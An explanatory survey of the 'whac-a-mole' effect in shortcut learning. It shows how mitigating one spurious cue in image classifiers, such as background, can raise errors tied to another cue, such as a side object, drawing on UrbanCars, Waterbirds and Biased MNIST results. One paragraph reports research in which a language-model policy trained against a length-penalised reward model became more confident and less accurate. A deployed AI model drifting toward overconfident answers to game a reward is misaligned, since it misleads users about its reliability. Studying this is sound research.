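# The whac-a-mole effect: when mitigating one shortcut increases a model's reliance on another

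## Shortcuts in trained models and what it means for one to replace another

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. Trained models often rely on several shortcuts at once. Stopping a model from using one of them can make it do worse on inputs where another shortcut points to the wrong answer. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this effect after the arcade game in which a player hammers down one mole and another pops up.

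A familiar example of a single shortcut comes from models that sort bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds sit on or near water and most of the landbirds do not, so a model can score well by relying mainly on the background, but it then fails on a landbird in front of a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses this as its running example. The survey also describes pneumonia models that depended on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag, and a model of sheet-metal quality that tracked production speed instead of the forces on the metal. An older name for the problem is Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

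The core feature is the part of the input that the label is about, here the bird itself. Which part that is depends on what the user wants. Someone sorting the same photographs by habitat would treat the background as core and the bird as the shortcut, even though the training data would look the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a short proof of what follows when bird and background both predict the label in training. The data then fit two tasks equally well, one about the bird and one about the background. Pictures where the two cues disagree have opposite labels in the two tasks, so whatever share of them a classifier gets right on one task, it gets wrong on the other. No method can therefore identify the shortcuts from the training data alone, and somebody has to supply a label, an edit or an assumption.

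Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry one photographer's signature. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does nothing to stop a model from learning either kind. It minimises average error on the training data, which contains pictures and labels but no explanation of why a label is right. Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why models then tend to rely on the shortcut. It may be easier to learn than the core feature, or less noisy. Very large models can also rely on the shortcut and memorise the few training pictures that break the pattern.

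### Two shortcuts in one picture

Much of the earlier work assumed one shortcut per dataset. Li and colleagues objected that real images contain many cues, and they built UrbanCars, a dataset in which every picture contains two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, city cars usually appear in city settings such as alleys, beside city objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in country settings such as forest roads, beside animals such as cows or horses. The car's body is the core feature, and the background and the object are the shortcuts.

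A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of each shortcut. With two kinds of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object there are eight groups, one of which holds the city cars on country backgrounds beside city objects. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. A gap is the accuracy on data like the training data minus the accuracy where a named shortcut misleads. (Sources often print it as a negative number.)

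Alavi rebuilt the dataset and trained a network on it in the standard way. The network was 98.5% accurate on data like the training data. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points when only the object was, and 61.4 points when both were. The 61.4-point drop is an average over city cars and country cars. Accuracy on the worse of these two groups, called the worst-group accuracy, was 20.0%.

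Li and colleagues introduced the separate gaps because worst-group accuracy measures only the pictures where every shortcut misleads at once. It cannot show that a model has got worse on one shortcut while getting better on another. However, a gap is a difference in accuracy, so it also narrows when a model gets worse on ordinary pictures.

### Ways of treating a shortcut

A mitigation is any change to the data, the training or the model that is intended to reduce reliance on a shortcut. Its coverage is the set of shortcuts it acts on.

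If every training picture has a label for the value of the shortcut, training can give the rare groups more influence. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) puts extra weight on the groups where the model's error is currently highest. Subsampling discards pictures from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which can remove much of the data. Using labels for both shortcuts on the car pictures, Li and colleagues found that subsampling cut the background gap from 15.3 points to 4.7, but also cut accuracy on data like the training data from 97.6% to 71.1%. Subtracting each gap from the matching accuracy shows that the subsampled model got about 66% right where only the background misled, compared with about 82% for the standard model, so it was less accurate even on those pictures.

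Shortcut labels are expensive, so other methods infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a standard model briefly, then trains a second model that gives much more weight to the pictures the first one got wrong. It assumes that these are mostly pictures where a shortcut is misleading. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts with a briefly trained model. It uses that model's predictions to split the training data into two parts in which the suspected cue relates differently to the label, then trains a model to perform well on both.

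Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of the network, which turns the network's internal features into a decision, on a set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This can work only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature.

Another approach changes the cue but keeps the class label. An engineer can paste the same bird onto a randomly chosen background, or add and remove a watermark at random, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. This requires knowing what kind of shortcut to look for, but not labeling the cue in each picture.

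In text, a cue is often harder to remove, for instance when the cue is that two sentences share most of their words. Researchers working with text often train a small bias-only model that has access only to the shortcut. They then train the main model with its predicted probabilities multiplied by those of the small model, a combination usually called a product of experts. This way, the main model gains little by repeating what the small model already predicts. They drop the small model before use.

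### What "amplifies another shortcut" can mean

Li and colleagues summarized their finding by saying that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others. That description can refer to three different events, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other two.

Most simply, one shortcut replaces another when mitigating the first lowers accuracy, compared with standard training, on examples where the second misleads. This is the whac-a-mole effect in the strict sense, and a test set that groups such examples separately is enough to detect it.

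A stronger claim is that the model's weight on the other cue has grown. Researchers test this by changing only that cue in the input and measuring how much the output changes. Salience is how strongly a cue influences the decision, in units that allow cues to be added and compared.

Accuracy can fall even if the model's weight on the remaining shortcut doesn't grow. Suppose the body of the car pushes towards the right answer with strength 2, and the background and the object each push for or against it with strength 3. If only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the answer is right. If a mitigation then stops the model from using the background, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The object's strength is still 3, but the background no longer cancels it. Alavi proves that a simple linear model can behave this way.

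Something similar appears in real networks. In Alavi's experiments on the car pictures, JTT reduced the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2 and widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. This looks like a switch from the background to the object, but by another measure the network depended on the object less than under standard training. When Alavi swapped only the objects, 13.7% of predictions changed, compared with 18.0% under standard training. Accuracy still fell from about 88% to about 76% on pictures where only the object was misleading. Roughly half of that drop reflects JTT's lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the object gap varied considerably over the three runs. Counting changed predictions is also a crude measure of how much weight the network gives the object, because it misses any influence too small to change a prediction.

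A finer measure gave a different result on bird photographs to which Alavi had added a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the backgrounds during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. It also raised the watermark's effect on the network's raw output from 2.6 to 3.3, so both events seem to have happened together. This rise should be interpreted with some care because the scale of the raw output can differ between trained networks, and Alavi advises comparing only the order of the cues across networks. In one run with a detailed log, randomising the backgrounds raised the average effect of editing the watermark from 1.54 to 1.68, but it raised the effect of replacing the bird with one of the other class from 9.39 to 12.51, so the watermark's effect shrank relative to the bird's even though it grew in absolute terms.

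The remaining sense applies to models that produce text instead of labels. Developers commonly train a chat model, called the policy, to earn high scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's preference judgements to score answers. "Amplification" here means that the policy moves towards a different unwanted feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way while subtracting a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. With the penalty set to zero, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, which suggests that the penalty was the cause rather than the training itself.

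Lamparth and colleagues liken this to the shortcuts of Li and colleagues. The cases are similar, but a classifier reads cues in pictures it is given, whereas a policy creates the features of its own answers. The cases also differ in how the weight on other features changes. Lamparth and colleagues analyse an idealised correction that subtracts the reward's measured dependence on length. On the data used for the measurement, this leaves the reward's measured dependence on every other feature exactly the same. The shift appears in the policy's answers after it has trained against the corrected reward.

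Studies usually measure accuracy but often describe the result as a change in the weight a model gives a shortcut. Li and colleagues, for example, mark a larger gap in their main results tables as "increased reliance on a shortcut relative to ERM". If only accuracy has fallen, the mitigation has exposed an existing dependence, and the natural next step is to treat that shortcut too. If the weight has grown, the mitigation has made the model more dependent on an untreated cue, and an engineer would have reason to doubt the method as well as the range of shortcuts it covers.

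How often does the effect occur, does it occur with shortcuts that nobody planted, and why does it happen in some groups and not in others? It also matters whether worst-group accuracy falls when another group loses accuracy. In Alavi's two examples, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% on the car pictures, and random backgrounds raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the birds, so the losses fell on groups that the standard model had classified fairly accurately. Does treating several shortcuts together avoid the effect, and does that still work when some of the shortcuts are unknown?

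## Image datasets with several planted shortcuts

Waterbirds, the dataset behind the example of birds and backgrounds, has become the most widely used test of methods against shortcuts. Its makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of the training birds in front of their matching habitat. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still uses these groups in the standard way, to test how well a model performs when the background doesn't match the bird.

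The Waterbirds test cannot reveal the whac-a-mole effect. Suppose a method stops a model from using the background, and the model starts relying on another cue, such as how large the bird is in the frame. Waterbirds has no group for pictures in which size points to the wrong label. If size also happens to predict the label in the test pictures, the method will appear to have worked.

To show one shortcut replacing another, a dataset needs at least two shortcuts in the same images, and some images where only one of them misleads. *SpurBreast* (2025) does not meet this requirement because it puts its two cues from real breast scans, the scanner's magnetic field strength and the vertical alignment of the image, in separate datasets. The regression benchmarks that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Shortcut to Nowhere* also have only one shortcut each, such as ethnic group when the task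 is to estimate age from a face.

### Building UrbanCars

Li and colleagues assembled each UrbanCars picture from three photo collections. The cars come from Stanford Cars, which sorts its photographs into 196 models. City cars are mostly sedans, hatchbacks, coupés and convertibles, and country cars are mostly pickups, vans and SUVs, although the Aston Martin V8 Vantage is a city car as a coupé and a country car as a convertible. The researchers used a segmentation network to cut out each car and discarded any cut-out that contained a person.

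The backgrounds come from Places, the same collection that Waterbirds uses. City backgrounds show alleys, crosswalks, downtown streets, gas stations, garages and driveways, while country backgrounds show forest, field and desert roads. Li and colleagues removed backgrounds that already contained people, cars or any of the side objects. A stray traffic light, for example, would have given the model an unlabelled second copy of the object cue. The side objects come from LVIS, a collection with outlines of individual objects. Fire hydrants, stop signs, street signs, parking meters and traffic lights go with the city, and cows, horses and sheep with the country. The car is in the centre, scaled to fit a square half as wide as the picture, and the side object is to its right at half that size.

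The training set has 4,000 pictures of each kind of car. The background matches the car in 95% of them, as in Waterbirds, and the object also matches in 95%. The two cues are independent within each kind of car, so the size of each group is 4,000 multiplied by the rates of its background and object.

| Background | Object | Share of each kind of car | Training pictures per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
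| matches | matches | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| misleads | matches | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
| matches | misleads | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| misleads | misleads | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

The results are easier to interpret because the background and the object vary independently for a given label. If an engineer reweights the images until the background no longer predicts the label, the object still matches the car 95% of the time. So if the model then does worse on images where the object doesn't match the car, it cannot be because reweighting made the object a better predictor.

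The shortcuts alone can give at most 95% accuracy on data like the training data. A model that followed only the background would reach that figure, and using the object as well would not raise it. Both cues are right in 90.25% of pictures and disagree in 9.5%. When they disagree, the model could only guess, because they are equally reliable, so its accuracy would be 90.25% plus half of 9.5%, or 95%. Standard training reached 97.6%, so the network must have learned something about the cars too.

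### Measuring a trade between shortcuts

The validation and test sets have 500 pictures each, and neither cue predicts the label in them. Each group has about 62 pictures per set, so one picture changes a group's accuracy by about 1.6 points. To estimate accuracy on data like the training data, Li and colleagues average the groups' test accuracies, weighted by the shares in the table above. They then calculate three gaps by subtracting from this average the accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading, only the object is, or both are. The third gap is needed because pictures where both are misleading barely affect the average. Getting all of them wrong would lower it by at most a quarter of a point.

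The following invented numbers show how worst-group accuracy can hide a trade between the two shortcuts.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | After treating the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 99 | 97 |
| Only the background misleads | 85 | 95 |
| Only the object misleads | 87 | 67 |
| Both mislead | 30 | 45 |
| Worst group | 30 | 45 |
| Plain average of the groups | 75.25 | 76 |

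Here the model loses 20 points of accuracy on images where only the object misleads, and the object gap grows from about 11 points to about 28. Yet worst-group accuracy rises by 15 points, and the plain average rises slightly. In *VB-Mitigator*, a software toolkit for comparing mitigation methods, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) recommend these two measures for datasets with several shortcuts. The measures help identify groups on which a model performs badly, but they can fail to show the whac-a-mole effect at all.

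### More cues, in simpler pictures

Handwritten digits make it easy to plant many more cues. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built Biased MNIST, where the model has to name a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. The seven cues are the colour of the digit, its position, the colour of the background, the shape and colour of distracting figures in the other cells, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each cue has ten possible values, one assigned to each digit. By default, in 70% of training pictures, a cue takes the value assigned to the digit shown, and in the rest it takes one of the other nine at random. In the test set, it takes the assigned value 10% of the time, the chance rate.

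Biased MNIST has seven cues with ten values each, which gives ten million combinations, too many to test one by one. Shrestha and colleagues instead split the test pictures once per cue, into those where the cue has its assigned value and those where it does not, and compared the two accuracies. In UrbanCars, the pictures where only the object misleads all have a background that helps, but in the Biased MNIST test pictures where one cue misleads, any other given cue helps only a tenth of the time. The test is therefore poor at detecting cases where the treated cue had been cancelling out an untreated one.

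The researchers also treated one cue at a time, and the effect depended on both the method and the cue. One method gave more weight to pictures with rare combinations of digit and background colour. It shrank the accuracy difference for background colour from 31.2 points to 3.1, almost entirely by lowering accuracy where the background had helped. Accuracy where each of the other six cues misled fell by roughly 3 points, but so did overall accuracy, from 42.0% to 39.0%. RUBi, which uses a bias-only model to focus training on examples where the shortcut fails, shrank the background difference to 4.2 points and raised accuracy where each of the other cues misled by 5.5 to 6 points. But when Shrestha and colleagues used RUBi against the colour of the digit, overall accuracy dropped to 24.0%, and the model did worse wherever any cue misled, including digit colour.

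*Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) describes Multi-Bias MNIST, another dataset with seven cues. Each image adds an item of clothing, a Japanese character and an English letter to a digit. The cues are these three additions, the colour of each one and the colour of the digit, and each cue was planted independently.

FB-Biased-MNIST has only two cues, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, with the strength of both cues set at 90%, 95% or 99%. Its description does not specify whether the two colours vary independently, which matters most at 99%. At that setting, independent colours would both mislead in only one picture in 10,000, while colours that always misled together would act as a single cue. Models are usually scored by overall accuracy on a balanced test set. Sarridis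 and colleagues call this insufficient in their later work on the toolkit, because a model can be more sensitive to one cue than to another.

### Many backgrounds, one cue

Spawrious looks more realistic, but it has fewer cues than its description suggests. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, such as beaches, jungles and snow. They then used a captioning model to help discard pictures without a visible dog. In the training data for their "many-to-many" splits, two breeds appear only in one pair of places and the other two only in another pair. The test set swaps the pairs.

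Although the pictures show four places, the background is the only planted shortcut, so a method that removed the model's reliance on it would leave no second one to test. The link between the pairs also holds in every training picture, so methods that give more weight to pictures that contradict it have none to use.

Lynch and colleagues checked that standard models use the background. Their networks scored 98–99% on pictures like the training data, but a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, scored between 53% and 84% on the three many-to-many splits. The mistakes were also consistent with reliance on the background. In one of the simpler splits, where each breed has its own usual background, the network labelled a bulldog on a mountain as a dachshund, the breed it had usually seen on mountains.

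### Does the model use the annotated cue?

Another approach uses a dataset's existing annotations instead of planting shortcuts. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, labels each face for 40 attributes, including gender, hair colour, make-up and glasses. Researchers can train a model to predict one attribute, then score it separately on pictures where each of several other attributes would suggest the wrong answer.

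Li and colleagues object that earlier studies of this kind did not check whether the model had learned the chosen attributes as shortcuts. An attribute can predict the label in the data without affecting the model's decisions. In that case, the model has no reliance on it to reduce, and a change in accuracy on that attribute's groups after a mitigation is weak evidence about whether one shortcut replaced another.

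A planted cue may become a shortcut for one network and not for another. In Biased MNIST, the position of the digit was as reliable a cue as the other six, but standard training produced a difference of only 6.7 points for position, compared with 35.9 for the colour of the digit. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network could not easily use position. When they added layers that give the network the coordinates of each part of the picture, the differences for position across the methods they tested rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6.

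Sarridis and colleagues made a similar check on CelebA before choosing their cues. They trained a standard model to predict gender from the unmodified photographs and tested it on seven attributes. Smiling made almost no difference, as the model was still 98.5% accurate on faces where smiling pointed to the wrong gender. Accuracy was 91.1% where lipstick pointed to the wrong gender and 86.7% where heavy make-up did, so they chose those two. Both cues match gender more often for men than for women. In the data, 80.6% of the women wear lipstick and 99.4% of the men do not, while for heavy make-up the figures are 66.3% and 99.7%.

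Even this check leaves some doubt, because people who wear heavy make-up often wear lipstick too. Some of the errors attributed to lipstick may come from make-up, and the photographs where either cue is misleading may be harder for other reasons. A more direct test would be to change only the lipstick in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

Examining a network's internal features gives weaker evidence that it relies on a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, examined a model trained to distinguish blond hair from other hair. Among the non-blond faces, bearded faces and young faces formed separate clusters, although the training had not used labels for either attribute. The network had therefore picked up information about beards and age, but it may not have used that information to classify hair colour.

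UrbanCars passes the basic check, since the standard model loses accuracy when either cue misleads. The table compares it with the other main designs.

| Dataset | Cues | How often a cue matches the label in training | Independent within a class? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 2 | 95% | Yes | Separate gaps for each cue and for both |
| Biased MNIST | 7 | 70% by default | Yes, each set separately | Accuracy difference for each cue |
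| FB-Biased-MNIST | 2 | 90%, 95% or 99% | Not specified | Overall accuracy on balanced data |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 1 | 100% between pairs | Does not apply | Test accuracy and types of mistake |
| CelebA, predicting gender | 2, chosen from 7 | 66.3% to 99.7% | Not controlled | Accuracy where each attribute misleads |

### Limits of planted cues

A planted cue has a known strength, and a researcher can change the cue without changing the rest of the picture. Neither is true of make-up in celebrity photographs. But planting the cues makes every UrbanCars picture a collage, with the car always in the same place and at about the same size. Li and colleagues reasonably consider these scenes more realistic than coloured digits, though some combinations, such as a cow beside a sedan in an alley, are still unusual.

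The independence of the cues in UrbanCars may matter more than how the pictures look. In real photographs, traffic lights usually stand on streets, so city backgrounds and city objects tend to appear together even among pictures of the same kind of car. Reweighting such data to break the link between background and label would also weaken the link between object and label, whereas pasting in random backgrounds would leave the object as predictive of the label as before. Results from UrbanCars could therefore overstate the side effects of reweighting on ordinary photographs, while being a better guide to methods that edit a single cue.

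Some newer benchmarks offer less control but more natural pictures. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) tested their method on coloured digits, on CelebA with lipstick and make-up, and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The COCO task is to predict a person's gender, labelled from words in the captions, and the cues are sports or outdoor objects and kitchen or other indoor objects. They argue that measures designed for one shortcut can miss the joint influence of related ones, so they also measure how the model treats each combination of cues. Such a combined score can show that reliance on the whole set has fallen, but separate results for each cue are still needed to detect whether the model relies less on one and more on another.

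Datasets with planted shortcuts also contain only the cues their designers thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises UrbanCars, Spawrious and similar sets for having few cues, narrow tasks and groups that are known in advance. Its benchmark tests general-purpose models that take both images and text on a wider range of misleading cues, and the best model scored 37.9%. This is evidence that reliance on shortcuts is widespread, but measuring the whac-a-mole effect would also require mitigating reliance on one cue and testing reliance on the others before and after.

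A method's results on one planted dataset are a weak guide to its results on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on others, and advise engineers to rely on the benchmark most similar to their problem. UrbanCars is a good match for data with a few strong, unrelated shortcuts that are already known.

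## What happened on UrbanCars when one shortcut was treated

Li and colleagues trained the same image network, a ResNet-50, on UrbanCars in the standard way and with a range of mitigations. They averaged each gap over six training runs. Standard training gave a gap of 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the side object was, and 69.2 when both were. Since the network was 97.6% accurate on data like the training data, it got about 82%, 86% and 28% of these pictures right. The first two gaps add up to only 26.5 points. The network was usually right when the car and one of the cues indicated the correct answer, but usually wrong when only the car did.

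Training lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data, and accuracy on the rare groups can change considerably between epochs. For each run, the researchers kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation pictures. They calculated this accuracy using labels for both shortcuts, even when the method used none in training. Shrestha and colleagues had already criticised comparisons in which methods benefit from such hidden knowledge. The reported results are probably better than a user without shortcut labels would get, because that user could not choose the epoch this way.

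When a method was given labels for only one shortcut, the researchers also used only those labels to choose which epoch to keep. A network could therefore get much worse on the other shortcut without affecting their choice. For standard training, at least, it made almost no difference which labels they used. The background gap was 14.6 points when they chose epochs using background labels and 15.4 when they used object labels, and the object gap was 11.3 and 11.0 points, respectively.

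### Labels for one shortcut

Li and colleagues tested GroupDRO, subsampling, DFR and domain-independent training (DI), giving each method labels for either the background or the object, but not both. DI gives the network a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue and combines the layers at test time. DFR refits the last layer on the same balanced set of pictures that subsampling keeps. A negative gap in the table means the network did slightly better on pictures where the cue was misleading.

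| Labels | Method | Accuracy on data like training (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | DI | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
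| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | DI | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

In all eight runs with a mitigation, the gap for the labelled cue narrowed and the gap for the other cue widened. Accuracy also fell on images where only the other cue was misleading, so the wider gap is not just an artifact of measuring differences. After subsampling on background labels, the network classified 56% of images correctly when only the object was misleading, compared with 86.5% after standard training. After subsampling on object labels, it classified 33% correctly when only the background was misleading, compared with 82% after standard training. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was mostly classifying these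 last images by their backgrounds.

As the last column shows, all eight mitigations shrank the gap on pictures where both cues misled, which were the pictures the standard network handled worst. Accuracy on them rose from about 29% to between 31% and 70%, though subsampling on object labels gained only about two points. The mitigations therefore moved errors from the hardest pictures to easier and much more common ones.

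Among pictures with a misleading object, the standard network got 86.5% right when the background helped and 29.3% when the background also misled. The average across the two kinds of background was 57.9%. After subsampling on background labels, the figures were 56.2% and 56.8%, for an average of 56.5%. A misleading object caused errors about as often as before, but the background now had little effect on accuracy. The same average was 54.3% with GroupDRO, about 61% with DFR and 68.6% with DI.

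The wider object gap in these runs is mostly what one would expect if the network had lost a background cue that used to help it, even if the object gained no influence. Alavi later proved this mechanism for a linear model.

The standard network averaged 55.5% on pictures with a misleading background. With object labels, GroupDRO, DI and DFR all stayed within about three points of that, but subsampling cut the average to 31.8%. This is the only one of the eight runs where losing a helpful cue doesn't seem to fully explain the result. Either the background's influence grew or the network learned less about the cars.

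### How much is due to discarded data?

Subsampling gives a good reason to suspect that the network learned less about the cars. Of the 8,000 training pictures, 400 have a misleading object, 200 for each kind of car. Balancing on the object therefore leaves four groups of 200, or 800 pictures in all, a tenth of the data. It also cuts the number of pictures with a misleading background from 400 to about 40. A network trained on so few pictures might learn the shapes of the cars poorly and depend on whatever cue still works. (Balancing on both cues leaves only 80 pictures, which probably explains why accuracy collapsed when Li and colleagues tried it.)

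Lost data can't explain the whole effect, because GroupDRO and DI use every picture and still more than doubled the gap for the unlabelled cue. But it could well explain why subsampling on object labels produced a larger background gap (60.2 points) than DI did (36.1 points).

DFR does not settle the matter. It refits the last layer on the same 800 balanced pictures but takes its internal features from a network trained on all 8,000. With object labels, its background gap grew only from 15.4 to 19.1. Li and colleagues conclude that refitting the last layer is a more conservative strategy, less effective against the labelled shortcut but less likely to make the other one much worse. That is reasonable, but the lost-data explanation fits the result just as well, because DFR's features came from ten times as many pictures. DFR also narrowed the object gap only from 11.0 to 8.6, so there was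 less lost reliance on the object for the background to replace.

A standard network trained on 800 randomly chosen pictures would be a better comparison. If its background gap were also near 60 points, the small dataset would explain most of subsampling's poor result. If the gap stayed near 15, balancing on the object would be the more likely cause.

### Augmentation, and why CutMix is different

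Li and colleagues tested twelve set-ups that use no shortcut labels in training, not counting Last Layer Ensemble, their own method for treating both shortcuts at once. In nine of the twelve, the gap for one cue was larger than under standard training, and they mark all nine as amplifying a shortcut. Three of those increases are smaller than one point, and the paper gives no figure for the spread between runs, so they could easily be chance.

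The three small increases came from Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of it, and a method that edits the pictures much more heavily. This third method trains on some copies where grey covers the car and others where random noise replaces everything except the car. It eliminated the object gap and cut the gap with both cues misleading from 69.2 points to 19.4, while the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0. It seems an exaggeration to say that this method amplified reliance on the background.

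Spectral decoupling, which penalises the network for very large outputs, reduced the object gap to 3.6 points and the gap with both cues misleading to 36.1. The background gap stayed at 15.0. So the gap for the remaining cue often widens on UrbanCars, but not always.

CutMix, a popular augmentation, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. It had the opposite effect, tripling the background gap to 45.0 points and reducing the object gap to 4.8. This was more than a trade between shortcuts, because the gap where both cues misled also rose, from 69.2 to 86.5, and the network classified only about 10% of those pictures correctly.

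Both cues mislead on these pictures, so a network that merely stopped using the object should do better on them. Performance dropped instead, so CutMix must have made the network depend more on the background or less on the car.

Li and colleagues suggest that the labels are responsible. If 70% of a mixed picture comes from a city-car picture, its label is 70% city, so training rewards predictions that match each source picture's share of the area. In UrbanCars, the square around the car covers a quarter of the picture and the square around the object covers a sixteenth. The background fills the rest, more than two thirds of the picture, so it dominates any measure based on area.

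The same tendency appeared on Waterbirds, where CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%. Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so CutMix can apparently strengthen the background's influence without weakening that of another planted shortcut. The explanation based on area is plausible, but the paper includes no direct test of it, such as making the cars larger.

### Why methods that infer the labels treat only one cue

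Methods that infer the labels find pictures where the shortcut fails by using a network that is either early in training or deliberately biased. JTT and EIIL use a standard network trained briefly, and on UrbanCars, training it for one more epoch changed which shortcut they treated.

| Method | Epochs for the reference network | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
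| Standard training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which standard training picks up the cues. They measured how often the network's answers, "city" or "country", matched the background and how often they matched the object on validation pictures, where neither cue predicts the label. After one epoch, the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, they matched the background less often, at 71.2%, and the object about as often as the background.

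After one epoch, the reference network's mistakes should mostly be pictures with a misleading background. JTT gives each of these pictures 100 times the usual weight, which teaches the final network that the background is unreliable. But the object and the background are independent within each kind of car, so the object still matches the label in about 95% of these pictures and remains an excellent cue after the reweighting.

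The evidence for the two-epoch result is weaker. JTT and EIIL both treated the object shortcut and did worse on the background, even though the reference network by then followed the two cues about equally. Its mistakes might therefore be expected to include similar numbers of misleading backgrounds and misleading objects, and the final network to improve on both. The rise in the object's influence is consistent with the result but doesn't explain why the background was left out. Counting the misleading backgrounds and objects among the reference network's mistakes would be a more direct check.

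Training the reference network for longer did not help. At 40, 50 or 60 epochs, the settings JTT's developers considered for Waterbirds, the final network's gaps were almost the same as under standard training. The background gap was between 14.8 and 15.8 points and the object gap between 10.7 and 11.0. A likely reason is that a reference network trained for that long gets nearly every training picture right, so it makes too few mistakes to be informative.

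Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts before the core feature. It narrowed the background gap to 11.6 points but widened the object gap to 18.4. Li and colleagues then added a second biased network, hoping that each would learn a different shortcut, but nothing in the method made them do so. All three gaps were slightly larger than under standard training, at 15.6, 12.7 and 71.2 points.

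DebiAN, which keeps updating its search for shortcuts while the main network trains, left gaps of 14.9, 10.5 and 69.0 points. It avoided the whac-a-mole effect on UrbanCars only because it barely changed the gaps.

### Digits with several cues

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), which introduced DebiAN, had already tested methods on two shortcuts at once. Its Multi-Color MNIST pictures show a digit with one colour on the left and another on the right, and both colours predict the digit in training. Every method except LfF was more accurate when the left colour matched the digit than when the right one did, which suggests that most of the networks still depended more on the left colour. This is evidence that the methods treated the two shortcuts unevenly, but it would show the whac-a-mole effect only if a method also did worse than standard training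 on pictures where the left colour was misleading.

Shrestha and colleagues' results on Biased MNIST don't show a clear swap of one shortcut for another either. Treating one of the dataset's seven cues either raised accuracy on the images where each other cue was misleading, or lowered both that accuracy and overall accuracy.

Part of the contrast with UrbanCars probably comes from the test pictures. In them, the treated cue rarely pointed to the right answer when another cue pointed to the wrong one, so relying on it less lowered accuracy only slightly. The training cues are also weaker, at 70% instead of 95%. Shrestha and colleagues averaged their Biased MNIST results over three runs, although they chose the training settings from one run each. Their results on the CelebA photographs deserve less weight because they come from single runs.

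### Repeating the UrbanCars experiment

The most useful check on the original results is Alavi's re-run, which trained for 100 epochs instead of 300 and averaged three runs. JTT, with a one-epoch reference network, again reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, raising the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. The gap when both cues were misleading fell from 61.4 to 16.5, nearly the same as the object gap, so a misleading background did little further harm when the object was already misleading. Although the standard network lost slightly more accuracy to misleading objects than to misleading backgrounds in this version of the dataset, JTT still reduced reliance on the background. This fits the learning-order explanation if the network again learns the background first.

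Results for other methods were more mixed. Sebra, which ranks training pictures by how strongly they show a shortcut, narrowed the background gap from 8.3 to 3.8 points but widened the object gap to 14.8. The standard deviation of the object gap over the three runs was 8.0, larger than the increase.

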